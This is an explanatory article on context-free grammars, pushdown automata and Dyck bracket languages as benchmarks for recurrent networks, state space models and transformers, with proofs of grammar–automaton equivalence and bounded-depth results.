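# Pushdown automata and context-free grammars as tests of neural sequence models

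## Grammars, stacks and the networks under test

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules that generates strings with parts nested inside one another, such as arithmetic expressions, computer programs or balanced brackets. A pushdown automaton is an abstract machine that checks such strings using a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the top item. Noam Chomsky developed context-free grammars in the mid-1950s to describe the sentences of human languages, and designers of programming languages soon adopted them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also used these grammars to test neural networks. They have a network read strings of brackets and check whether it keeps track of which brackets are still open.

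Bracket strings reproduce the nested dependencies of English and leave out everything else about the language. In "The keys that the guard carries are heavy", the plural "keys" agrees with "are", and a complete pair, "guard" and "carries", sits between them. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, describe nested dependencies of this kind as foundational to natural language syntax.

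### Why brackets need a stack

When the string `([]{})` is checked from left to right, each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. For the third symbol, `]`, that is `[`. For the sixth, `)`, it is `(`, which came five symbols earlier, with two complete pairs in between. A checker can keep track of the open brackets with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. Adding an item is called "pushing", removing one is called "popping", and the order is described as last-in, first-out. A queue, which returns the oldest item first, would fail at the third symbol because it would return `(` as the partner of `]`.

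Counting is not enough to check nesting either. A checker could keep a running count for each type of bracket, adding one at every opening and subtracting one at every closing. On `([)]`, no count drops below zero and both end at zero, so the checker accepts the string even though the two pairs cross. The counts record how many brackets of each type are open, but not the order in which they opened.

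### Languages, machines and grammars

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The empty string, written ε, has no symbols. A language is a set of strings, usually an infinite one. For example, one language over the alphabet {a, b} contains every string of zero or more a's followed by the same number of b's: ε, `ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb` and so on. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) defines a recogniser as any computational device that takes a string and either accepts or rejects it. A recogniser's language is the set of strings it accepts.

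The simplest recogniser is the finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states, starts in one of them, and moves from state to state as it reads. It accepts if it stands in an accepting state when the string ends. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) give a small example with three states, of which state 1 is the start and state 3 accepts:

```
state 1:  on a go to 2;   on b go to 3
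state 2:  on b stay in 2; on c go to 3
```

This machine accepts `b` and any string consisting of an `a`, zero or more `b`s, and a `c`. It rejects a string if the table has no entry for the next step. Its only memory is its current state. It is in state 2 after both `abb` and `abbbbb`, so its later behaviour cannot depend on which of the two it read. A language is regular if some finite-state machine recognises it. No such machine can recognise matched brackets nested to any depth, because it would need a different state for each depth and has only finitely many.

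A context-free grammar works in the other direction and produces strings. It has terminal symbols, which appear in the finished string, and nonterminal symbols, which serve as placeholders. Each rule replaces one nonterminal by a string of symbols, whatever stands to its left or right, and this indifference to the surroundings is what "context-free" means. Two rules generate the language of a's and b's above:

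```
S → a S b
S → ε
```

Applying the first rule twice and then the second once gives S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aabb. The first rule adds each a together with a b, so the string always has as many a's as b's.

A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack attached. Each move depends on the current state, the next input symbol and the top of the stack, and a move may change the state, push a symbol or pop one. For the same language two lines suffice:

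```
state 1:  on a push A;  on b with A on top, pop it and go to 2
state 2:  on b with A on top, pop it
```

The automaton accepts if the stack is empty when the input ends. It rejects `aab` because one A remains on the stack, `abb` because no A is left to remove for the second b, and `abab` because state 2 has no move for the second a. Context-free grammars and pushdown automata define the same class of languages, the context-free languages.

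### Dyck-k, depth and the stack top

The standard test language in this field is Dyck-k, the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. Its grammar has one rule for each type and one rule that ends the process:

```
S → (i S )i S     for each type i from 1 to k
S → ε
```

Here `(i` and `)i` are the opening and closing brackets of type i. The first S on the right-hand side produces whatever goes inside the pair, and the second produces whatever comes after it. With round, square and curly brackets as the three types, the derivation of the opening example takes seven steps:

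```
S ⇒ (S)S ⇒ ([S]S)S ⇒ ([]S)S ⇒ ([]{S}S)S ⇒ ([]{}S)S ⇒ ([]{})S ⇒ ([]{})
```

The grammar cannot derive `([)]`. Any rule that produces `(` also produces its matching `)` in the same step, with an S between them, and S derives only balanced strings. The string between the round brackets of `([)]` is `[`, which is not balanced.

The matching automaton is equally small. In Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, it needs just a single state, because the stack does all the work. It pushes every opening bracket. At a closing bracket it pops the top item and compares the two types. On the valid string it runs as follows, with the top of the stack on the right:

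| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | push | `([` | 2 |
| `]` | pop `[`, types agree | `(` | 1 |
| `{` | push | `({` | 2 |
| `}` | pop `{`, types agree | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | pop `(`, types agree | empty | 0 |

The input is over and the stack is empty, so the automaton accepts. On `([)]` it stops one symbol before the end:

| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards | Depth |
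|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | push | `([` | 2 |
| `)` | pop `[`, types differ: reject | – | – |

Depth and the stack top, both shown in these tables, recur throughout the research. The depth at a position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed so far, which for a correct beginning equals the height of the stack. The depth of a whole string is the largest depth at any position. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Both depend on the order of the symbols. For example, `([]{})` passes through depths 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, while `([{}])`, the example used in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), contains the same six symbols and reaches depth 3.

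The depth and the top of the stack determine what may follow any valid prefix, as Hayakawa and Sato (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*. An opening bracket of any type may always come next. At depth 0, the string may also end, but no closing bracket may follow. At any greater depth, the only closing bracket allowed is the one that matches the top of the stack. A machine that tracked only depth would accept `([)]`. The paper also covers Shuffle-Dyck, a looser language in which brackets of different types may cross. For that language, a machine needs only one counter per bracket type.

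Focusing on brackets loses little generality, because Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then renaming or deleting symbols. Many experiments use Dyck-(k,m), a restricted version that Hewitt and colleagues introduced, in which at most m brackets may be open at any point.

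### How the networks read a string

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first uses a lookup table to turn each symbol of the alphabet into a vector, a list of numbers. It then applies only multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers used in these calculations, until the outputs fit the examples. The types of network differ in how they pass information from early symbols to later ones.

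A recurrent neural network (RNN) goes through the string one symbol at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simple RNN, which goes back to Jeffrey Elman in 1990, computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of the symbol at position t, $h_{t-1}$ the previous state, W, U and b are weights that stay the same at every step, and σ squashes each entry into a fixed range. The state has the same size after five symbols as after five thousand. When the network reaches the last bracket of `([]{})`, the state is all it has left of the first five symbols, and if the opening `(` has left no trace there, no later step can recover it.

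The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell, with its own update:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current symbol and the previous hidden state, and $z_t$ is the proposed new content. An entry of the cell survives the step almost unchanged if its forget gate value is close to 1, and disappears if the value is close to 0. A further gate controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. This design was meant to make training easier over long stretches of input, but the memory still has a fixed size.

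State space models are a newer family of recurrent networks. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, describe them as a potential alternative to transformers in large language models. In the notation of Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, one layer computes

$$h_t = A(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

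so the old state only undergoes a multiplication, entry by entry, and an addition. Neither A nor B depends on the old state, whereas an LSTM's gates do. Two such updates in a row therefore combine into one update of the same form, and a computer can work out many steps at once instead of waiting for each to finish. In some models A is the same at every step. In Mamba, the model that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed, it changes with the input, so that the current symbol influences what the state keeps. Real models stack several such layers, with further processing between them.

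*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no running state of this kind. It keeps a vector for every position and exchanges information between positions through attention. Each position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update position t, an attention head compares the query at t with the keys at all the positions available to it, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Most models used for prediction add a causal mask, which limits each position to itself and the positions before it. In `([]{})`, a head at the final `)` that put nearly all its weight on position 1 would find the matching `(` directly, however many complete pairs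 lay in between.

Gu and Dao describe the trade-off in terms of compression. Attention leaves the earlier symbols uncompressed, but it compares all pairs of positions, so its work grows as the square of the length. A recurrent network does a constant amount of work per symbol, but it can use only what its state has preserved of the earlier ones. To match brackets, the recurrent network has to store the open brackets, in order, in a fixed number of entries, while the transformer still has every bracket available and has to pick out the right one.

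### Positions and the start token

Attention computes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out that a transformer without a mask or positional information is therefore insensitive to order. Such a network could not distinguish `[()]`, which is correct, from `([)]`, which is not, because both contain the same four symbols and end in `]`.

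The usual remedy is a positional encoding, a vector that depends on a symbol's position and that the network adds to the symbol's own vector. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Other designs learn a separate vector for each position, and Yao and colleagues use a single number, the position i divided by the length n. Recurrent networks don't need a positional encoding because they receive the symbols in sequence.

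Many experiments also put a special start token before the string and an end token after it. The end token marks a complete string, so a network should predict it only where the depth is 0. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) treats the start token as a way for a transformer to represent the empty stack, when attention has no open bracket to point to. The start token can also reveal position. If a head with a causal mask spreads its weight evenly over t symbols, the start token's share is 1/t, which shrinks along the string. Hayakawa and Sato use the mask and start token together in place of a positional encoding.

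### The parts of a benchmark

A synthetic benchmark is a test whose examples are generated by a program rather than taken from collected text. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) divides such a test into a grammar, a method of sampling strings from its language, a training set, a test set and a measure of accuracy. The designer must also choose the task, which may be to judge whole strings, name the symbols that can come next, or name the type of a closing bracket.

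An infinite language has no natural "average" string, so experimenters must choose how to sample from it. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) uses a common method in which opening and closing a bracket are equally likely wherever both are legal, so each of the k opening brackets has probability 1/(2k). Testing whether a model can judge whole strings also requires incorrect strings. Random sequences of brackets are usually so unlike correct ones that the problem becomes too easy, so Butoi and colleagues make half of their proposals by inserting, replacing or deleting a few symbols in a correct string. They then use an exact membership check to discard any proposal that is correct.

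Experiments usually split training and test strings by length. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 training strings from Dyck-(30,5), each at most 40 symbols long, and test strings of up to 2,560 symbols. Its second test set contains strings that begin with a random run of opening brackets and then repeat one short group of opening and closing brackets. Length generalisation means correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training, and depth generalisation means correct behaviour on strings more deeply nested than any in training. Many experiments also use a validation set to help decide when to stop training and which trained network to keep.

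These languages are useful as tests because a program of a few lines can compute the right answer for a string of any length. The experimenter can produce as many new examples as needed and vary their length, depth and number of bracket types. English does not allow this control, because its sentences often contain several cues to the same verb form, and a correct answer does not reveal which of them the network used. With brackets, the correct depth and stack top are also known at every position, so Sharma and colleagues can compare them with the numbers inside a trained network as well as with its answers.

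Training examples do not determine the language, even when there is an exact answer key. Butoi and colleagues observe that the pattern in any finite set of strings can be validly extended to longer strings in infinitely many ways. A correct string of 40 symbols can nest at most 20 deep, so a training set that stops at that length fits Dyck-2 and Dyck-(2,20) equally well, and only the experimenter knows which of the two the test will use.

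## Why grammars and pushdown automata define the same languages

The proof that context-free grammars and pushdown automata define the same languages consists of two procedures, both of which can be done by hand. One converts a grammar into an automaton that accepts exactly the strings the grammar generates, and the other converts an automaton into an equivalent grammar. The details matter for testing neural sequence models because they show which languages require an automaton to guess and how far bracket languages can stand in for other context-free languages.

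The recipes need a slightly more general automaton than the small ones above. A move can replace the top symbol of the stack with several symbols or with none, and can do so without reading any input. More than one move may be possible in the same situation. The stack begins with a single start symbol, and the automaton accepts a string if at least one sequence of moves reads the whole string and leaves the stack empty. No move is possible once the stack is empty.

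### From a grammar to an automaton

The automaton for a grammar has one state and starts with S on the stack. It has two kinds of move, which the lecture notes *Pushdown Automata and Stack-Based Parsing* (2016) call "predict" and "match":

- Predict: if a nonterminal is on top, choose one of its rules and replace the nonterminal by the right-hand side, with the leftmost symbol on top. Read nothing.
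- Match: if a terminal is on top and the next input symbol is the same, pop the terminal and read the symbol.

For Dyck-2 with round and square brackets, the rules are S → (S)S, S → [S]S and S → ε. The table shows the accepting run on `([])`. The top of the stack is on the left, so that the stack reads in the same direction as the input.

| Stack | Input still to read | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| `S` | `([])` | predict S → (S)S |
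| `(S)S` | `([])` | match `(` |
| `S)S` | `[])` | predict S → [S]S |
| `[S]S)S` | `[])` | match `[` |
| `S]S)S` | `])` | predict S → ε |
| `]S)S` | `])` | match `]` |
| `S)S` | `)` | predict S → ε |
| `)S` | `)` | match `)` |
| `S` | none | predict S → ε |
| empty | none | accept |

After the automaton reads `([`, the stack is `S]S)S`. Without the S's, this is `])`, the two closing brackets needed to match `([`. The simpler automaton in the previous section stores the opening brackets instead.

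To see that the recipe is correct, we can write the input read so far in front of the stack contents. The rows then become S, (S)S, (S)S again, ([S]S)S and so on, which are the steps of a derivation with some repeated. The same holds for any grammar. A match moves one terminal from the stack to the input read so far, so the combined string doesn't change. A predict move applies a rule to the nonterminal on top of the stack, which is the leftmost in the combined string because only terminals precede it. The combined string is therefore always derivable from S. When the automaton accepts, the stack is empty and the combined string is the input, so the grammar generates it.

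Conversely, take any string that the grammar generates. Each rule can be applied whatever symbols surround the nonterminal, so the order in which a derivation rewrites its nonterminals doesn't affect the result, and the string has a derivation that always rewrites the leftmost one. The automaton can follow that derivation. Terminals to the left of the leftmost nonterminal never change, so they agree with the input, and the automaton matches them until the nonterminal reaches the top of the stack. It then applies the same rule as the derivation and repeats these steps until both the stack and the input are used up.

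With this grammar for Dyck-2, the next input symbol always determines which rule to use: the first for `(`, the second for `[`, and the third for anything else. In many grammars, the next symbol is not enough to choose the rule. The lecture notes describe a program that parses "does this flight include a meal" by trying the rules in order. It first assumes the sentence starts with a noun phrase, tries "that", "this", "a", "Houston" and "TWA" as the first word, and backtracks after each failure before it considers a question. Such a program may never stop if the grammar has a rule like S → SS, because it can keep replacing S with SS without reading a symbol. The proof still holds because it only requires that some sequence of moves succeeds. In a 2004 interview quoted in the notes, Chomsky named this conversion as the one result of the period with any linguistic significance, because "it's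 what underlies every parser".

### From an automaton to a grammar

Converting an automaton into a grammar takes more work, because an automaton has states and a grammar has none. The solution is to use each triple ⟨p, X, q⟩ as a nonterminal, where p and q are states and X is a stack symbol. This nonterminal should generate exactly the strings that the automaton can read while going from state p with X on top of the stack to state q with X removed, leaving everything below X untouched.

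Write a move as `p, a, X → r, Y1…Yn`. In state p with X on top, the automaton reads a, goes to state r and replaces X by Y1…Yn, with Y1 on top. If the move reads nothing, a is ε. Let the automaton start in state p0 with Z on the stack. The grammar has these rules:

```
S → ⟨p0, Z, q⟩
      for every state q

⟨p, X, r⟩ → a
      for every move with n = 0

⟨p, X, qn⟩ → a ⟨r, Y1, q1⟩ ⟨q1, Y2, q2⟩ … ⟨qn-1, Yn, qn⟩
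      for every move with n ≥ 1 and every choice of states q1, …, qn
```

The last line follows the way a stack works. After the move, the automaton has to remove Y1 before it can reach Y2, and Y2 before Y3. Removing Y1 leaves it in some state q1, from which it starts removing Y2. Since q1 depends on the input, the grammar contains a rule for every possible combination of states. Rules for combinations that never occur add no strings to the language, because they involve a triple that generates no string.

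The following automaton accepts one or more a's followed by equally many b's:

```
1, a, Z → 1, A
1, a, A → 1, AA
1, b, A → 2, ε
2, b, A → 2, ε
```

The recipe yields ten rules: two for S, two from the first move, four from the second, and one from each of the others. Both moves that remove an A end in state 2, so ⟨1, A, 1⟩ and ⟨2, A, 1⟩ generate nothing, and neither does ⟨1, Z, 1⟩. Five rules remain once those triples are gone:

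```
S → ⟨1, Z, 2⟩
⟨1, Z, 2⟩ → a ⟨1, A, 2⟩
⟨1, A, 2⟩ → a ⟨1, A, 2⟩ ⟨2, A, 2⟩
⟨1, A, 2⟩ → b
⟨2, A, 2⟩ → b
```

If we write T for ⟨1, A, 2⟩ and replace ⟨2, A, 2⟩ with b, the rules simplify to S → aT, T → aTb and T → b. For example, they generate aabb through the derivation S ⇒ aT ⇒ aaTb ⇒ aabb.

The general proof is by induction on the number of moves the automaton makes while it reads a string w, goes from p to q and removes X. If the first move removes X, w is the symbol a that this move reads, and the second kind of rule generates it. Otherwise the first move replaces X with Y1…Yn. The rest of w then splits into n pieces, the first ending when Y1 is gone, the second when Y2 is gone, and so on. The automaton reads each piece in a shorter run that removes a single Y. By the induction hypothesis, the matching triples generate the pieces, and the third kind of rule joins them. In the other direction,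 the first rule in a derivation from ⟨p, X, q⟩ corresponds to a move, each triple on the rule's right-hand side has a shorter derivation, and the automaton can perform the corresponding runs one after another.

Converting any pushdown automaton to a grammar and then back produces an equivalent automaton with a single state. The grammar's triples become the new automaton's stack symbols, so its stack holds the information that the old one kept in its states.

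Chomsky (1962), in *Context-Free Grammars and Pushdown Storage*, proved both directions of the equivalence and described the results as joint work with Schützenberger. Oettinger (1965), in *Automatic Processing of Natural and Formal Languages*, credited Chomsky and R. James Evey with independent proofs. Evey (1963) presented *Application of pushdown-store machines* at a computer conference. Schützenberger's paper, *On context-free languages and push-down automata*, came out in September 1963, according to MIT CSAIL's bibliography of his work. To get from an automaton to a grammar, Chomsky's proof replaces the machine with one that never erases, rather than using triples. Where the original would erase a symbol, the new machine writes a second symbol that cancels it, so a successful run leaves a string of matched pairs.

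### Machines that never guess

A pushdown automaton accepts an input if at least one sequence of moves succeeds, even if others fail. It is deterministic if it never has more than one possible move, so each input leads to a single run.

Dyck-k has a deterministic automaton, because the one-state machine from the previous section never has a choice of moves. The rule for acceptance has to change slightly, though, because a deterministic machine that stopped as soon as its stack was empty would stop after the first pair of `()()`. Deterministic machines instead accept by ending in an accepting state, which this one enters whenever no bracket is open.

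Even-length palindromes, strings such as `abba` that read the same in both directions, require a nondeterministic pushdown automaton. Over the letters a and b, their grammar is S → aSa, S → bSb and S → ε. If the middle were marked, as by the c in `abcba`, a deterministic machine could push every symbol before the mark and then pop one for each symbol after it, checking that the two match. Without the mark, the machine has to guess when to switch from pushing to popping. For `abba` there are five possible switch points, from before the first symbol to after the last, and only the one between the two b's leads to acceptance.

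A pushdown automaton has to guess to recognize palindromes. Suppose a deterministic one has read n a's, two b's and another n a's. This string is a palindrome, so the automaton must accept it, which requires comparing the two runs of a's and uses up its record of n. But the input may continue with m a's, two b's and m a's. The whole string is then a palindrome exactly when m equals n, and the automaton no longer has a record of n to check this. A rigorous proof must also rule out every other way of storing n, but this is the central idea.

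A nondeterministic pushdown automaton must still read its stack, though only when it erases a symbol. Chomsky showed that automata restricted in this way can recognise every context-free language. If the automaton doesn't read the symbols it erases either, its stack is only a counter, and it cannot recognise these palindromes.

An ordinary computer has to try the alternatives, which can be slow. Oettinger described an English parser that worked like a pushdown automaton and explored every possible sequence of moves. It took 42.4 minutes to find 94 analyses of one 38-word sentence. A later version, which recognised each well-formed part of the sentence only once, took 0.2 minutes. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that standard algorithms for an arbitrary context-free grammar take time proportional to the cube of the string's length, while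 parsers for programming languages rely on determinism and take linear time.

### Guessing and ambiguity

A grammar is ambiguous if it gives some string more than one structure, meaning more than one derivation that always rewrites the leftmost nonterminal. The bracket grammar S → SS, S → (S), S → ε is ambiguous because it can build `()()()` by joining the first pair to the other two, or the first two pairs to the last. The grammar S → (S)S, S → ε generates the same strings but gives each only one structure. A language is unambiguous if at least one unambiguous grammar generates it.

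A language can be unambiguous and still require a pushdown automaton to guess. The grammar above gives every even-length palindrome exactly one derivation, because the outermost two letters determine the first rule, the next two the second, and so on inward. An automaton reading from left to right must guess where the middle is, but at most one of its guesses can succeed.

Some context-free languages are inherently ambiguous, meaning that every grammar for them gives some string more than one derivation. One example is the language of strings of a's, then b's, then c's with as many a's as b's or as many b's as c's. A grammar can have one set of rules for each condition, but a string such as `aabbcc` meets both, so it has two derivations.

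| Kind of context-free language | What an automaton needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | no guesses | Dyck-k; palindromes with a centre mark |
| Unambiguous but not deterministic | guesses, of which at most one sequence succeeds | even-length palindromes |
| Inherently ambiguous | guesses, of which several sequences succeed on some strings | a's, b's and c's with the first two or the last two numbers equal |

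Every deterministic language is unambiguous, because its automaton has only one run on each string and that run yields only one derivation. The languages in all three rows are context-free.

### The Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem

The previous section mentioned Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem as a reason for testing with brackets. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro (2016), in *An enduring trail of language characterizations via homomorphism*, trace its history. It states that a language L is context-free if and only if

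$$L = h(\text{Dyck-}k \cap R)$$

for some number k of bracket types, some regular language R and some map h. The map replaces each bracket by a fixed string, which may be empty. The regular language acts as a filter. It discards bracket strings that break some local rule, such as a ban on certain neighbours, and Dyck-k takes care of the nesting.

The theorem follows from the automaton, and Hoogeboom and Engelfriet (2004) also present a characterisation by Dyck languages as a consequence of the equivalence between grammars and pushdown automata. The derivation starts with an automaton for L that begins and ends with an empty stack and looks at the stack only when it pops. We can assume that each move pushes or pops exactly one symbol, since a longer move can be split into several and a move that does neither can push a dummy symbol and then pop it. Each pair of a push move and a pop move for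 the same stack symbol gets its own bracket type. An accepting run can then be written as a string of brackets, with an opening bracket for each push and a closing bracket of the same type for the pop that removes the pushed symbol.

The stack is last-in, first-out, so this string belongs to Dyck-k. Let R be the set of strings in which the first move begins in the start state, each later move begins in the state where the previous one ended, and the last move ends in an accepting state. A finite-state machine can check this because it only needs to compare adjacent moves. Let h replace each bracket with the input symbol that its move reads, or with nothing if the move reads nothing. The strings in both Dyck-k and R are exactly the accepting runs, and h turns each run into the string that the automaton accepted.

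For the converse, suppose k, R and h are given. A pushdown automaton can guess a bracket string one bracket at a time, using its stack to check that the brackets match and a finite-state machine to check that the string is in R. It also compares the image of each bracket under h with the next part of the input. So every language of this form is context-free.

The language of n a's followed by n b's needs only one type of bracket. Let R be the set of bracket strings in which no opening bracket follows a closing one. The balanced strings in R are ε, `()`, `(())`, `((()))` and so on. If h maps `(` to a and `)` to b, their images are ε, `ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb` and so on. Because every a comes from an opening bracket and every b from a closing one, a recogniser can restore the brackets as it reads and then run a Dyck machine on them.

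Even-length palindromes need two types and the same kind of filter. The map turns both `[` and `]` into a, and both `(` and `)` into b. The balanced string `[()]` becomes `abba`. In general, the first half of a palindrome comes from opening brackets, and the second half from their partners in reverse order. This time the map erases the difference between opening and closing. Each letter of `abba` has two possible sources, so sixteen bracket strings have this image. The filter leaves five of them, one for each place where the opening brackets might stop:

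| Letters taken as opening brackets | Bracket string | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| none | `]))]` | no |
| first | `[))]` | no |
| first two | `[()]` | yes |
| first three | `[((]` | no |
| all four | `[(([` | no |

The palindrome automaton has to choose between these same five guesses. A Dyck recogniser given all five could pick out the balanced string at once, but the input is `abba`, and producing the candidates is extra work.

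### From Dyck to other context-free languages

Hayakawa and Sato take the theorem to suggest that the Dyck language has "an essence of context-free languages", and study transformers on Dyck-k for that reason. This is a fair argument for the test, because a finite-state machine can handle the filter but not unbounded nesting, and Dyck-k contains little besides such nesting. But a network that handles Dyck-k may still fail on other context-free languages.

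A class of machines can recognise every Dyck language without being able to recognise every context-free language. Deterministic pushdown automata are an example. They can recognise Dyck-k for every k, as well as its intersection with any regular language, because the automaton can run the regular language's finite-state machine in its own states. But no deterministic pushdown automaton recognises the even-length palindromes, a context-free language whose grammar has three short rules.

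No choice of brackets and map for the palindromes removes the need to guess. If a finite-state device could restore the right brackets without guessing as it read the letters from left to right, combining it with a Dyck machine and the filter would produce a deterministic pushdown automaton for the palindromes, which does not exist. The same argument applies to the refinements of the theorem that Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro describe, including versions in which the map erases no brackets or the number of bracket types depends only on the alphabet of L.

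The refinements have had little practical use either. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro found very few real applications of the theorem, if any, and suggest this is probably because a parser has to solve "the inverse problem caused by the homomorphism". They describe one attempt, a parser by Hulden, which builds a finite-state machine for all the bracket strings that could have produced the sentence, applies the filter, and then extracts the balanced strings. This method takes cubic time, whereas a stack machine checks a given bracket string in a single pass.

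The inference is safer where the brackets can be read directly from the symbols, as in the language of a's and b's or in a programming language with `begin` and `end`. A recogniser for such a language needs a Dyck recogniser and a finite-state device. But the theorem is about languages, not the particular set of weights in a trained network. A network that has learned Dyck-2 has not learned any particular filter or map, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would learn them with further training.

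Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to recognise both kinds of language by accepting or rejecting whole strings. The best of five training runs reached 83 per cent accuracy on Dyck-2 and 68 per cent on even-length palindromes, and a variant that repeats some of its layers and receives extra blank symbols reached 87 and 72 per cent. Palindromes scored lower, as one would expect from their missing brackets. The complexity of the nesting is unlikely to explain the gap, because the palindrome grammar never has more than one nonterminal on the right-hand side of a rule, while the Dyck grammar has two. Neither model mastered Dyck-2, however, so these scores don't show how a network that had mastered it would do on palindromes. They also don't show that transformers can't recognise palindromes. Earlier theoretical work, which Jerad and colleagues cite, found idealised transformers of fixed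 depth that recognise each of the two languages, though under different assumptions about attention and numerical precision.

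## What changes when the depth is limited

Dyck-k allows any number of brackets to be open at once, so a machine for it needs a stack that can grow without limit. Dyck-(k,m) contains only the Dyck-k strings in which at most m brackets are open at any point. With round and square brackets, `([()])` reaches depth 3 and belongs to Dyck-(2,3) but not to Dyck-(2,2). The string `()[]()[]` belongs to both, as does any longer row of such pairs, because the limit applies to depth, not length. The rule for the next symbol changes only at depth m, where no opening bracket is allowed and the only legal symbol is the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack.

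Limiting the depth makes the language regular, so a finite-state machine can recognise it without a stack. That makes the bounded language easier to justify as a model of human sentences but a weaker test for stacks.

### One state for each stack

A stack that never holds more than m brackets has only finitely many possible contents. A finite-state machine can have a separate state for each of them, and every bracket it reads takes it from one to another. Two of the states for Dyck-(2,3) look like this:

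```
state "([":    on ( go to "([(";  on [ go to "([[";  on ] go to "(";  on ) reject
state "([(":   on ) go to "([";   on (, [ or ] reject
```

The machine starts in the state for the empty stack and accepts if it ends there. It also has a reject state, which it never leaves. There is one stack with no brackets, k stacks with one bracket, k² with two, and so on, so the number of states besides the reject state is

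$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^m$$

For Dyck-(2,3) this gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. For Dyck-(30,5) it gives 1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 + 24,300,000 = 25,137,931.

Regular expressions, which describe a language by joining and repeating simpler pieces, lead to the same conclusion. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses them for a single bracket type, with a as the opening bracket, b as the closing one and a star for any number of repetitions. The strings of depth at most 1 are (ab)\*, and those of depth at most 2 are (a(ab)\*b)\*. Each further level puts the previous expression between an a and a b and repeats the result. (The bounded languages even belong to a smaller class, the star-free languages, which matters for transformers.)

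### Why no two stacks can share a state

No machine can do this with fewer states. Suppose a machine is in the same state after `((` as after `([`. If the input continues with `))`, the machine must either accept both strings or reject both, but only the first is correct.

The same argument works for any two different stacks. The sequence of closing brackets that empties one stack, starting with the partner of its top bracket, must fail on the other. Either a closing bracket meets an opening bracket of another type, the stack runs out too early, or a bracket stays open at the end. Every stack therefore needs its own state, so 15 and 25,137,931 are the smallest possible numbers of states.

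The argument also shows the depth by which a finite-state machine must fail on Dyck-k when depth is unlimited. A machine with 1,000 states must fail on Dyck-2 by depth 9, because there are 1,023 different stacks of nine brackets or fewer. At least two of them share a state, so the machine gives the same answer for both when it reads a suffix that correctly closes only one. A machine with more states still fails, but at a greater depth.

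The bounded language requires little memory. A memory of b bits can distinguish $2^b$ cases, so distinguishing the $k^m$ full stacks takes $m \log_2 k$ bits. With two or more bracket types, the shorter stacks add less than one bit. Rounded up to whole bits, Dyck-(2,3) needs 4 and Dyck-(30,5) needs 25, regardless of the string's length.

Hewitt and colleagues apply this count to recurrent networks. If the network's state consists of d numbers with p bits each, it can take at most $2^{dp}$ values, and so

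$$2^{dp} \geq k^m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

The bound holds no matter how powerful the computation that updates the state is, and Hewitt and colleagues constructed networks that come within a constant factor of it. The bound does not apply to transformers because they can look back at earlier symbols.

### Why researchers limit the depth

Part of the case for limiting depth comes from linguistics. In centre-embedding, one clause stands in the middle of another and separates the outer clause's subject from its verb. In "The cart the horse the man bought pulled broke", three subjects are followed by their three verbs in reverse order, like the closing brackets of `([{}])`. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, examined 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages, including English, Finnish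 and Latin. The deepest had three levels of embedding. In speech, multiple centre-embedding was practically absent.

Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG*, measure depth slightly differently, as the number of unfinished fragments that a certain kind of parser must hold in memory. Just before the word "man" in the sentence about the cart, the parser holds three fragments: "the cart", "the horse" and "the". They cite an analysis of a large collection of *Wall Street Journal* text in which 47.38 per cent of the sentences need depth 2, 38.32 per cent depth 3 and 6.26 per cent depth 4.

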